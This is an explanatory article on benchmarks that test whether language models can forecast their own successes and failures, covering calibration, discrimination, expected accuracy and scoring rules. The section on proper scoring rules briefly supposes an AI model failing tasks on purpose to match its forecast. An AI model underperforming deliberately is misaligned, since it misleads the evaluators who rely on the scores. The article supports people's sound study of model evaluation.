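# Metacognition benchmarks for language models: testing whether a model can predict its own failures

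## What these benchmarks measure that accuracy tests do not

A metacognition benchmark tests how well a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) predicts its own successes and failures. The model estimates its chance of succeeding at each task, and the testers compare that estimate with how it then performs. Most AI benchmarks are accuracy tests, which count how many tasks a model gets right. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

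Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A solves 90 and, before every task, puts its chance of success at 100%. Model B solves only 60 but correctly predicts which 40 it will fail. An accuracy test ranks A above B, 90 to 60. But A's predictions don't show which ten of its answers are wrong, so its user has to check all 100 to find them. B's user can accept 60 answers without checking them and get the other 40 tasks done some other way.

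Which model the user should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a task that B marks and the user leaves undone earns nothing, and each wrong answer the user accepts carries a fixed penalty. If the penalty is three points, A's 90 right answers and ten wrong ones total 60, the same as B's total. If the penalty is higher, B is the better choice. The threshold drops if someone else can take over the marked tasks. For example, if a colleague can finish each of them with effort equivalent to half a point, B's total rises to 80, and the two models tie at a penalty of one point. If the penalty is close to zero and nobody can take over the marked tasks, A is clearly the better choice.

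The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical settings where a system may need to answer "I don't know" because the evidence conflicts or key facts about the patient are missing, so that the case goes to a clinician.

Model A's blanket certainty can also mislead the people who read its answers. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, write that language models tend not to express doubt, while people rely heavily on words like "probably" when deciding how far to trust an answer. Omitting these words may therefore increase trust, whether or not the answer deserves it. Steyvers and Peters suspect that non-experts are especially vulnerable because they have less to judge by besides the answer's style.

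### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

In this literature, a model's confidence is its numerical estimate of the chance that it will succeed at a task, or that an answer it has already given is correct. The term does not imply that the model feels sure.

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated probabilities and its observed success rates. A well-calibrated model passes about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. Model A, which forecasts 100% on every task and passes 90% of them, is overconfident by ten percentage points. Discrimination (psychologists often call it sensitivity) is how well the forecasts rank the tasks a model will pass above those it will fail, regardless of how high or low the forecasts are overall. Model A has no discrimination because it gives every task the same forecast.

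A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell which tasks it will fail, and vice versa. If Model A gave 90% confidence for each of 100 tasks and made ten mistakes, its calibration would be perfect, but its confidence scores wouldn't help a user find the mistakes. If Model B gave 55% to each task it was going to solve and 45% to each task it was going to fail, its calibration would be poor, but a user who noticed the pattern could separate the successes from the failures without error by drawing a line at 50%.

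Discrimination matters more than calibration for finding failures, but calibration matters when a user has to weigh a particular answer against the consequences of being wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses three, an answer is worth accepting only if its chance of being right is above 75%. The user can apply that rule only if the answers to which the model assigns 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time.

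Real models fall somewhere between these made-up ones. Steyvers and Peters show results for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's confidence therefore carried some information about which answers were right, but it was too high overall. Several formulas score calibration and discrimination, separately or together, and the choice of formula can change which model scores higher.

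### Monitoring and control

Metacognition means cognition about cognition, but researchers dispute how much self-awareness it requires. Proust (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Metacognition*, describes one camp that counts uncertainty as metacognitive only when a creature explicitly judges that it is uncertain, and another that also counts feelings of uncertainty and so credits animals and infants with metacognition. The second camp's evidence comes largely from tests that let the subject opt out. In one memory experiment, three-year-olds could skip items, and in a later forced-choice test they remembered the items they had accepted better than the ones they had skipped. Children that age cannot yet reason well about mental states, including their own.

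Benchmarks for language models do not have to settle this dispute, because they need only a behavioural definition: a model has metacognitive ability to the extent that its forecasts about itself match its results and its actions make use of those forecasts. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the same approach to every ability they discuss, looking at what a system accomplishes and staying neutral about how. Liu and colleagues note that some researchers believe language models have no real metacognition and only reproduce patterns from their training text. A high score would not refute that view, but even if the view is right, an accurate forecast is just as useful to the person relying on it.

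The standard division of metacognition comes from *Metamemory*, by the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), which splits thinking into two levels. At the object-level, a person does the ordinary work, such as trying to remember a word. The meta-level represents how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back down to start, continue or stop an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

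Nelson and Narens describe an experiment that shows how monitoring and control interact. College students studied items at their own pace and were told to study each one until they were sure of getting it 100% correct on an upcoming recall test. They then recalled 49% of the items. The natural interpretation is that they wrongly judged themselves ready (monitoring) and so stopped studying too soon (control). Nelson and Narens suggest this could happen because people who check an item just after studying it may be retrieving it from short-term memory, which is little indication of whether they will remember it later. They also want to know more about the role of motivation, so poor monitoring may not be the only cause.

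In a language model, monitoring is the model's forecast of its own failures, and control is what it does with that forecast, such as declining the task, asking for help or spending longer on the problem. Model B's 40 marks show perfect monitoring. If B had then submitted the 40 wrong answers without passing on the marks, its control would have been worthless despite the same perfect monitoring.

Nelson and Narens also treat people's reports about their own minds as behaviour whose accuracy an experimenter can check against performance. Early astronomers took the telescope's image at face value, but a student of optics examines the telescope itself to learn where it distorts, and Nelson and Narens approach introspection in the same way. Scoring a language model's forecasts follows this logic too. The tester records Model A's forecast of 100% and compares it with the result, without having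 to believe it.

### From human confidence to model forecasts

Experiments on self-prediction began with human memory. Proust traces them to Josef Hart, who showed in 1965 that when people cannot recall something, their feeling of knowing it fairly reliably predicts whether they will remember it. John Flavell, a child psychologist, coined "metacognition" in the 1970s. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) retell his classroom example, in which older children who studied for a while and said they were ready for a test usually were, while younger children who said so usually were not.

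Katyal and Fleming explain why questionnaires fail to measure metacognition. Someone with a good memory and good insight into it will rate their memory highly, but so may someone with a poor memory and poor insight. Comparing one overall rating with a test score is better but still ambiguous, because a person who rates themselves too highly may lack insight or may just tend to give high ratings. Psychologists therefore collect a judgement on each of many trials and check whether confidence rises and falls with performance. Similarly, a language model's single rating of its chemistry ability could be right by luck, but forecasts for each of a hundred chemistry problems show whether it can tell which ones it will get right.

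Some evidence from people also suggests that self-knowledge can fail on its own. Katyal and Fleming cite studies from the 1980s suggesting that certain brain lesions impair patients' judgements about their memory but not the memory itself. Ability and self-knowledge are much harder to separate in healthy people and in language models, because task performance affects most measures of self-judgement.

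Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an early, influential study of self-prediction in language models, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times, with some randomness in its word choice, and calculated the share of right answers for each question. They then trained the model to predict that share from the question alone, before it answered. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

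On trivia questions that the model had not seen in training, the largest model's forecasts were well calibrated, and they ranked a question it knew above one it did not about 86% of the time. (A question counted as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.) Kadavath and colleagues then tried the forecasts on other kinds of task without further training. This ranking accuracy was 93% for arithmetic, but only 69% for writing short Python functions, 62% for school mathematics problems and 61% for supplying the missing last word of a passage. Calibration on new tasks was often poor, mostly because the forecasts were too low. On the missing-word task, they were low for nearly every item, whether or not the model could do it.

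The ranking figures rose when Kadavath and colleagues trained the forecasts on trivia, arithmetic, Python and missing words together. The figure for missing words reached 85%. The figure for school mathematics, which they still kept out of the training, reached 75%, although the forecasts there went from too low to too high. They also tested confidence after answering, by showing a model its own answer and asking whether it was true. When the largest model gave an answer more than a 50% chance of being true, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

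Poor calibration can be easy to correct, which affects how much weight to give it. Versions of the models trained further to be helpful and harmless assistants looked badly miscalibrated at first, but a single adjustment, which made all their probabilities less extreme by the same rule, largely fixed this on three different tests. This kind of adjustment cannot give a model discrimination it lacks, so it would not help Model A's user identify which ten answers were wrong.

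These results come from 2022 models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they don't show what current models can do. The basic design is still in use: get a forecast before the model answers, then score it against the model's own answers. Kadavath and colleagues raised a doubt in a footnote that also remains, which is that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether that particular model can answer it.

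Researchers have changed how they get the forecast. For P(IK), they attached an extra output to the model. They also tried asking the model for a percentage in ordinary language, but early experiments showed no great benefit. Later researchers often just ask the model directly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the researchers ask the model whether it knows the answer to a question and tell it to reply "Yes" only if it is sure.

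In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match the full range of human cognitive abilities. They list ten such abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each, they would give AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same range of unpublished tasks, then see where each system's performance falls among the human results. They identify metacognition as one of the areas most lacking good tests.

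Their account of metacognition keeps Nelson and Narens's monitoring and control and adds metacognitive knowledge, which is what a system knows about its own abilities and habits in general. Under monitoring they list "confidence calibration", defined as the ability to estimate accurately how likely an action is to succeed or a response to be correct. This requires more than calibration in the narrow sense. A model that gave its average success rate for every task would be calibrated in that sense, but it would hardly count as estimating each task accurately.

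DeepMind opened a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to get the missing tests built. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced five tracks, one of them for metacognition, with $200,000 in prizes and entries open from March 17 to April 16.

The blogger zxsimon entered the metacognition track of a DeepMind hackathon and won a prize with a teammate in the executive-functions track. zxsimon's post, *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, gives two reasons to doubt the most obvious kind of metacognition test, which relies on a model's stated confidence. The number may be a by-product of how the model generates text or of its training, with no meaning for the model itself. Even if the number is accurate, it may not influence what the model does next.

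The first worry is weaker than it sounds, because scoring forecasts against results shows whether they are informative, however the model produced them. The second worry points to a real gap. A test that collects only forecasts measures monitoring but not control, which is why zxsimon preferred having models bet on their answers.

### Other tests with the same name

Some benchmarks described as tests of metacognition do not involve self-prediction. In their survey, Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and report that researchers often use the word to mean that a model reflects on its output and revises it. *FINAL Bench*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, presents 100 tasks with hidden traps as a test of "functional metacognitive reasoning", and describes self-correction as the real bottleneck on the way to AGI. Other tests in the survey examine how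 a model handles edits to its stored knowledge, or whether it updates its beliefs during a debate. MetaMedQA, a medical test, includes questions about made-up concepts and questions with no valid answer, to see whether a model notices these flaws.

These abilities are worth testing, but a model could have them and still be bad at forecasting its own results. Spotting a made-up disease depends more on medical knowledge than on self-knowledge. Self-correction is closer, since a model has to notice a mistake before it can fix it, but accuracy tests already count the corrected answer. Model B could have told its user about all 40 of its failures without being able to fix any of them. From here on, "metacognition benchmark" means a test of whether a model can predict its own success and failure.

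## What the model is asked to forecast, and what counts as the right forecast

The designer of a metacognition benchmark has to decide when to ask the model for a forecast, which property of the output it should forecast, and what to compare the forecast with. These decisions affect the score. The same model can seem poor at assessing its own abilities when asked before a task and fairly good at it when asked afterwards.

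### Before, during or after the attempt

A tester can ask for a model's confidence before it attempts a task (an in-advance forecast) or after it has answered (after-the-fact confidence). In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) collected both kinds of confidence rating from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale first showed each model only the question, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to answer correctly, from 0 to 100%. The model then answered normally, reasoning step by step. Finally, Kale showed it the question and its answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct.

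Before answering, a model can base its forecast only on the question and whatever it can tell about its own abilities. (A reasoning model may work out the answer before giving its forecast, even if told not to.) After answering, it can also check its work for mistakes. The two estimates can differ and both be right. A model that solves a kind of problem 70% of the time should forecast a 70% chance of success, but if it then runs into a contradiction halfway through, it should have little confidence in its answer.

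A forecast made before the task helps a user decide whether to give it to the model, and a confidence estimate made afterwards helps the user decide whether to accept the answer. An estimate made partway through can show whether to stop or call for help. For this reason, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues also asked coding agents for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through their tasks.

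In Kale's experiment, answering before forecasting made the biggest difference for Claude in mathematics. When Claude forecast in advance, it had a 50% chance of ranking a problem it would solve above one it would fail, which is no better than guessing. When it forecast after answering, the chance was 79%. The other changes were within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 went from 72% to 75% in mathematics, both models gained four or five points on trivia, and Claude fell from 77% to 70% on logic puzzles.

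*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) also tested five smaller open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Ranking accuracy was higher for estimates made after answering than for those made before in all 15 combinations of model and subject, but only by two to eight points, and the later estimates took 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation.

Kale notes that most earlier work measures confidence after the answer. The reason may be partly historical. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that researchers took their idea of calibration from systems such as image classifiers, which always give the same output for the same input, so it made sense to attach confidence to that output. Measuring confidence after the answer is also convenient, since the tester only has to collect and grade one answer per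 question.

After-the-fact confidence is a less direct test of self-knowledge, however. Once an answer exists, a different model could check it just as well, so a good score may show skill at checking answers rather than self-knowledge. Confidence may also depend on how the tester presents the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented as the user's, and reports overconfidence in the model's own. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that models' reported confidence in their answers follows commitment more closely than correctness.

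### One answer or expected accuracy

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Testers commonly mark just one answer. For example, Kuan, Huang and Lee tested models that answer questions about audio recordings in *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026). They marked a single answer, generated with very little randomness, then drew ten others that varied more, only to estimate the model's uncertainty.

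Yang and colleagues argue that an estimate of whether a model can solve a question should instead match the model's expected accuracy, the share of correct answers it would give if asked the same question many times. Formally, a model's expected accuracy μ on a question x is the probability that C = 1 for an answer the model samples for x, where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They call agreement with expected accuracy "capability calibration" and agreement with the correctness of a single answer "response calibration".

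Both can be measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and forecasts 0.7. Its loss against expected accuracy is (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0. Its loss against a single answer is 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest average that any forecast made in advance could achieve.

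Yang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two losses always equals the variance of correctness:

Loss against expected accuracy = average loss against single answers − average of μ(1 − μ)

Expanding both squares proves this. For a forecast s, the average of (s − C)² is s² − 2sμ + μ, because C is either 0 or 1 and so C² equals C. The loss against expected accuracy, (s − μ)², is s² − 2sμ + μ². The first exceeds the second by μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ), which is 0.21 when μ is 0.7.

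This gap does not depend on the forecast s. If the model had forecast 1.0 for the same question, it would have lost 0.30 on average against single answers and 0.09 against expected accuracy, again a difference of 0.21. With enough questions, both targets therefore rank methods of forecasting the same model's success in the same order, but with fewer questions luck can change the order. Yang and colleagues compared three forecasting methods across 21 combinations of model and question set, and in six of them scoring against single answers could change which method won. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, this happened in 12.3% of simulated trials on one set of mathematics problems and 6.0% on another.

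Scoring forecasts against single answers causes more trouble when comparing models. Suppose one model has a 70% chance of solving each question and forecasts 70% every time, while another always solves 70% of the questions, never solves the rest, and correctly forecasts which ones it will solve. Both models' forecasts match their true chances of success, but the first gets an expected Brier score of 0.21 and the second gets zero, only because the first model's answers vary more.

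The theorem assumes that the forecast is the same whichever answer the model then gives, but after-the-fact confidence can depend on the answer. A perfect checker of the 70% question would give 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. Its loss would be zero against single answers but would average 0.21 against expected accuracy. An in-advance forecast should therefore be scored against expected accuracy, and after-the-fact confidence against the mark on the answer.

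Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, tested this pairing by training two models to give one estimate before thinking and another after answering. They rewarded the first estimate for matching the model's success rate over several attempts and the second for matching the mark given to that answer, then repeated the training with the targets swapped. On three question sets unlike the training problems, swapping made calibration worse for both models. For the larger model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on trivia rose from 11 to 26 percentage points. On problems like those in training, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped. Finlay and colleagues scored only the estimate given after answering, so these results don't show whether the pairing also improves forecasts made in advance.

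### Planning repeated attempts

Expected accuracy is useful when a model can try a problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the 70% question, four attempts give a 99.2% chance. Someone who judged the model's ability from one wrong answer would predict a 0% chance for any number of attempts.

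Yang and colleagues tested such predictions with three open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, one of the three, predicting the result of 64 attempts from whether a single answer was correct gave a mean squared error of 0.154. Predicting it from the measured expected accuracy gave an error of 0.0005, which is unsurprising because the formula uses that accuracy.

The more informative result comes from a realistic estimator called a probe, a simple formula trained on marked examples to estimate expected accuracy from the model's internal activity as it reads the question. Its error for Qwen3-8B was 0.013. Across three models and four attempt counts, the probe beat the single mark in 11 of 12 comparisons on MATH-500, but in only 7 of 12 on harder AIME contest problems.

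Expected accuracy can also help divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. The method repeatedly assigns the next attempt to the problem whose chance of being solved would rise most. If a problem has expected accuracy p and has already been assigned k attempts, one more adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving it. At 70% expected accuracy, the first three attempts add 0.70, 0.21 and 0.063. At 20%, even the sixth attempt adds 0.066, slightly more than the third attempt at the easier problem.

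For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, allocating attempts according to each problem's measured expected accuracy solved the most problems at every budget. The probe and the model's own stated forecasts performed about equally well, and both beat giving every problem the same number of attempts. With the other models and on AIME, they often, but not always, beat equal allocation. The calculation counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so a user would still need some way to recognise the right answer.

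### Which forecasts come closest, and at what cost

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of getting a forecast. The table shows Brier scores against expected accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and how much text the model has to generate for each forecast.

| Method | Text generated | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | None | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
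| Probability stated in words | A full reply | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Probability of replying "Yes" when asked if it can answer | One word (a full reply for gpt-oss-20b) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Probe | None | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 20 full answers | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Leaving aside the compute-heavy agreement method, the probe had the best score on all seven question sets for Olmo and on five of seven for Qwen. For gpt-oss-20b, the stated probability was best on all seven, in most cases after a correction learned from marked examples. On TriviaQA, this correction improved its score from 0.12 to 0.08 (lower is better). Without the correction, Qwen's stated probabilities scored worse than random numbers on three of the seven sets. Asking a model for a forecast can therefore work very well or very badly, depending on the model.

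Agreement among a model's answers is a poor sign that they are correct when the model keeps making the same mistake. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Olmo was right less than 2% of the time, but its answers agreed often enough that the agreement method scored 0.114, compared with 0.013 for the probe (lower is better).

Probes transfer poorly to other subjects. One trained on gpt-oss-20b's results in school mathematics scored 0.86 on SimpleQA, worse than the 0.30 scored by random numbers. Building a probe also requires many marked answers in advance, although ten per training question worked about as well as 100.

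A good probe score shows that a model's internal activity contains information about whether it will succeed, but not that the model can report or use that information. A benchmark of self-prediction therefore still has to score the model's own forecasts.

### Forecasting other properties of the output

Success or failure is the simplest thing to forecast, but it doesn't suit every task. A delivery route can be valid and still be 20% longer than the best one. For such tasks, a tester can ask the model how close it will come to the best solution, similar to the forecasts of solution quality in Meta-HCH-Bench.

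A model can also predict properties of its output that have nothing to do with quality. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, gave 15 models three tasks of this broader kind:

- **Word associations.** The model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it saw a set of words and predicted which of them would be on its list.
- **Refusals.** The model predicted whether it would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some dangerous. It then responded to the request in a new session, and in a third session it judged whether that response had answered it.
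- **Difficulty.** The model sorted groups of four exam questions from easiest to hardest for itself. Ezra and colleagues counted questions it got right as easier than those it got wrong, and then counted shorter responses as easier than longer ones. The score was the share of pairs in the right order.

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 73% across the tasks, compared with the 50% that Ezra and colleagues give for guessing. Only three models averaged above two-thirds. o4-mini also came first on word associations, but with only 63%. The models predicted far too many words. Since most of the words offered were not on their lists, answering "no" every time would have scored above 50%, so even 63% may reflect little self-knowledge.

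Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% at predicting its own refusals, well below guessing. For nearly all the models, most errors were requests that the model expected to refuse but then answered. Each model later judged for itself whether it had refused, so some of these errors may be misjudged responses. Ezra and colleagues also counted replies in the wrong format as errors, so the scores partly reflect how well a model follows instructions.

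Large models scored around 70% at sorting questions by difficulty, and small ones around 60%. Four reasoning models got more of the exam questions right than four comparable models without reasoning (88% against 80%), but sorted them no better (68.3% against 68.7%). Because the models got so many questions right, the correct order for most pairs depended on response length, so this task measures how well a model predicts the length of its responses more than how well it predicts its mistakes.

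Scores on the three tasks were nearly uncorrelated. Self-prediction may therefore be several separate skills, although noisy tests would also produce low correlations. The average score correlated at 0.59 with general ability on other benchmarks, which Ezra and colleagues describe as not very high. They also asked each model to write a question that it would probably get wrong, and nearly all the models wrote questions they could answer. One small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin.

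### Building an answer key for each model

Testers can't observe expected accuracy directly, so they usually estimate it from the share of right answers among k answers to the same question. Kadavath and colleagues used 30. The standard error of this estimate is √(μ(1 − μ)/k), where μ is the expected accuracy. If μ is 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points with ten answers, 16 with 30 and nine with 100. Keeping the margin within five points for any value of μ would take nearly 400 answers per question.

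A benchmark's overall score needs fewer answers per question, because errors on individual questions partly cancel out. Yang and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and then recalculated their results from random subsets of different sizes. For most combinations of model and question set, the Brier scores and the ranking of forecasting methods were stable with 100 answers per question, and often with fewer.

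Sampling error also adds μ(1 − μ)/k, on average, to the Brier score. For the 70% question, this is 0.0021 with 100 answers, 0.021 with ten, and 0.21 with one, which is the average score of a perfect forecast against a single answer. With at least two answers per question, a tester can estimate this error term and subtract it. This makes scores easier to compare across models but does not change the ranking of methods for one model, since the same amount is subtracted from every method's score.

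Repeated sampling takes a lot of computing time. The seven test sets that Yang and colleagues used contain about 5,100 questions, so answering each one 100 times requires more than 500,000 answers per model. That is feasible for small models and short questions. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied took up to 15 minutes per task, so 100 attempts at each of 100 such tasks could take 2,500 hours of running time.

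The tester has to repeat this work for every model. A history question has the same answer for every model, but the correct forecast of a model's chance of getting it right might be 90% for one model and 10% for another. The tester also needs a new key for each new version of a model, and may need one when the same model is given a different prompt or access to a search engine.

Smaller changes may matter less. When Yang and colleagues reduced the randomness in their models' word choice, average accuracy barely changed. The ranking of trivia questions by expected accuracy also stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between the old and new settings. The correlations were lower on school mathematics, at 0.64 to 0.87, but the models got nearly all of those questions right almost every time, so tiny changes could reorder them.

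Some tests use one answer key for all models, which takes much less work than making a key for each model. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for example, has a 200-question task that tests whether a model can track and describe its own reasoning, and lists the task as not model-specific. However, a shared key cannot record which questions a particular model will get wrong.

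## How forecasts of success and failure are scored

Once a tester has a model's forecasts and its results, the next step is to choose a formula that turns them into a score. The usual formulas can disagree about which forecaster is better. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and solves six. Three forecasters each estimated its chance of success on every task beforehand:

- Forecaster A said 60% every time.
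- Forecaster B said 90% for the six tasks the model went on to solve and 50% for the four it failed.
- Forecaster C said 95% every time.

In a metacognition benchmark the model makes the forecasts itself, but separate forecasters make it possible to compare different forecasts of the same results.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.106 | 0.363 | 0 |
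| Logarithmic score | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 0 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.56 | −0.51 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0 |

B comes first on every measure except expected calibration error, where A is perfect.

### The Brier score and honest forecasts

Write s for a forecast, y for the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and N for the number of tasks. The formula for the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is then:

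Brier score = (1/N) Σ (s − y)²

Each of A's forecasts costs (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the model succeeds and 0.6² = 0.36 if it fails. Six successes and four failures average 0.24. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, and random numbers would average 0.33, so C did worse than random numbers would be expected to do. (Brier's original formula also counts the forecast of failure, which doubles every score, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.)

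A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this property essential for evaluating forecasts. The Brier score has it, as the algebra in the previous section implies. If the true chance of success is μ, a forecast of s has the expected score

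μ(1 − s)² + (1 − μ)s²
= (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The forecaster cannot change μ(1 − μ), and (s − μ)² is zero only when s equals μ. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. One is the absolute difference between forecast and result, without squaring. With this formula, a forecaster who believed the chance of success was 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) but only 0.30 by saying 100%. Counting how often the forecast is on the correct side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 51% and 100% get the same score.

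This matters even if language models never deliberately game a test, because developers can train a model to improve its score, and researchers compare scores to choose between forecasting methods. With an improper measure, both training and selection can favour less accurate forecasts. But properness only concerns how forecasts are reported, and does not stop a model from failing a task on purpose to match its forecast.

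### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper:

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) Σ [y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

If a model forecasts success with probability s, its logarithmic score is −ln s after a success and −ln(1 − s) after a failure. This score differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for one forecast is at most 1, but a forecast of 100% followed by a failure has an infinite logarithmic score.

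Language models often state complete confidence in wrong answers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro said exactly 100 for 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those, so roughly one in seven of all its answers was wrong despite a stated confidence of 100%. A benchmark using the logarithmic score would have to cap such forecasts. The penalty for each of these mistakes would be 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%, so the choice between these caps would change Gemini's average score by about 0.3.

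Gneiting and Raftery describe another way to compare the two scores, based on the decisions people make with forecasts. Suppose a user gives the model a task only if the forecast is above a threshold c. In the earlier example, where a right answer earned one point and a mistake lost three, c was 75%. If the two losses are scaled to add up to 1, the loss is 1 − c for skipping a task the model would have gotten right and c for attempting one it gets wrong.

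If the model would succeed and the forecast is s, every user whose threshold is above s wrongly skips the task, and their losses over all thresholds from s to 1 add up to (1 − s)²/2. If the model would fail, users with thresholds below s wrongly attempt the task, and their losses add up to s²/2. These totals are half the Brier penalties, so the Brier score measures how much users lose by relying on the forecasts, with equal weight on every threshold. Gneiting and Raftery show that the logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as high at 1% or 99% as at 50%. The logarithmic score suits cases where the difference between a 99% and a 99.9% chance of success matters and the model's forecasts are fine-grained enough to express it.

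### Skill compared with the base rate

A Brier score of 0.24 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The Brier skill score compares it with a simple reference forecast, usually the base rate:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference)

A forecaster that always gives the base rate ȳ has a Brier score of ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is 0.24 in the example. A did this, so its skill is zero. B's skill is 1 − 0.106/0.24 = 0.56, and C's is 1 − 0.3625/0.24 = −0.51. A user would have been better off with only the model's average success rate than with C's forecasts.

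Yang and colleagues used random numbers as their baseline, which is easier to beat than the base rate. Their formula for the expected score of random numbers implies that always forecasting a model's average accuracy ȳ scores better by 1/12 + (ȳ − ½)², which is at least 0.083. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities scored 0.246, which beat random numbers, but always forecasting the average would have scored 0.203 or lower, so the stated probabilities had negative skill.

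Even the base rate can be too easy to beat. In weather forecasting, the long-run average ignores trends and seasons, so Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* recommends comparing a forecast with the best alternative that is easily available. Benchmarks that mix subjects have a similar problem. Suppose a model solves 90% of the history questions and 30% of the chemistry questions in a test with equal numbers of each. Forecasting 90% for every history question and 30% for every chemistry question gives a Brier score of 0.15, and a skill score of 0.375 against the overall rate of 60%. The forecaster gets that skill score without distinguishing between questions within a subject. If the reference were each subject's success rate, the skill score would be zero.

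Skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the same results determine both the forecaster's score and the reference score. Gneiting and Raftery note that the possible gain from misreporting under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A tester can avoid the problem by using a base rate from other tasks to fix the reference score in advance.

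### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the tester groups together all tasks that received the same forecast. If group k has nₖ tasks, a forecast of sₖ and a success rate of ȳₖ, then

Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(sₖ − ȳₖ)²
Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(ȳₖ − ȳ)²
Uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

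Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy.

A has a single group, with a forecast and a success rate of 60%, so its reliability and resolution are both zero. B has two groups. All six tasks in the 90% group succeeded and all four in the 50% group failed:

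Reliability = 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0)² = 0.106
Resolution = 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.106 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.106 |
| C | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |

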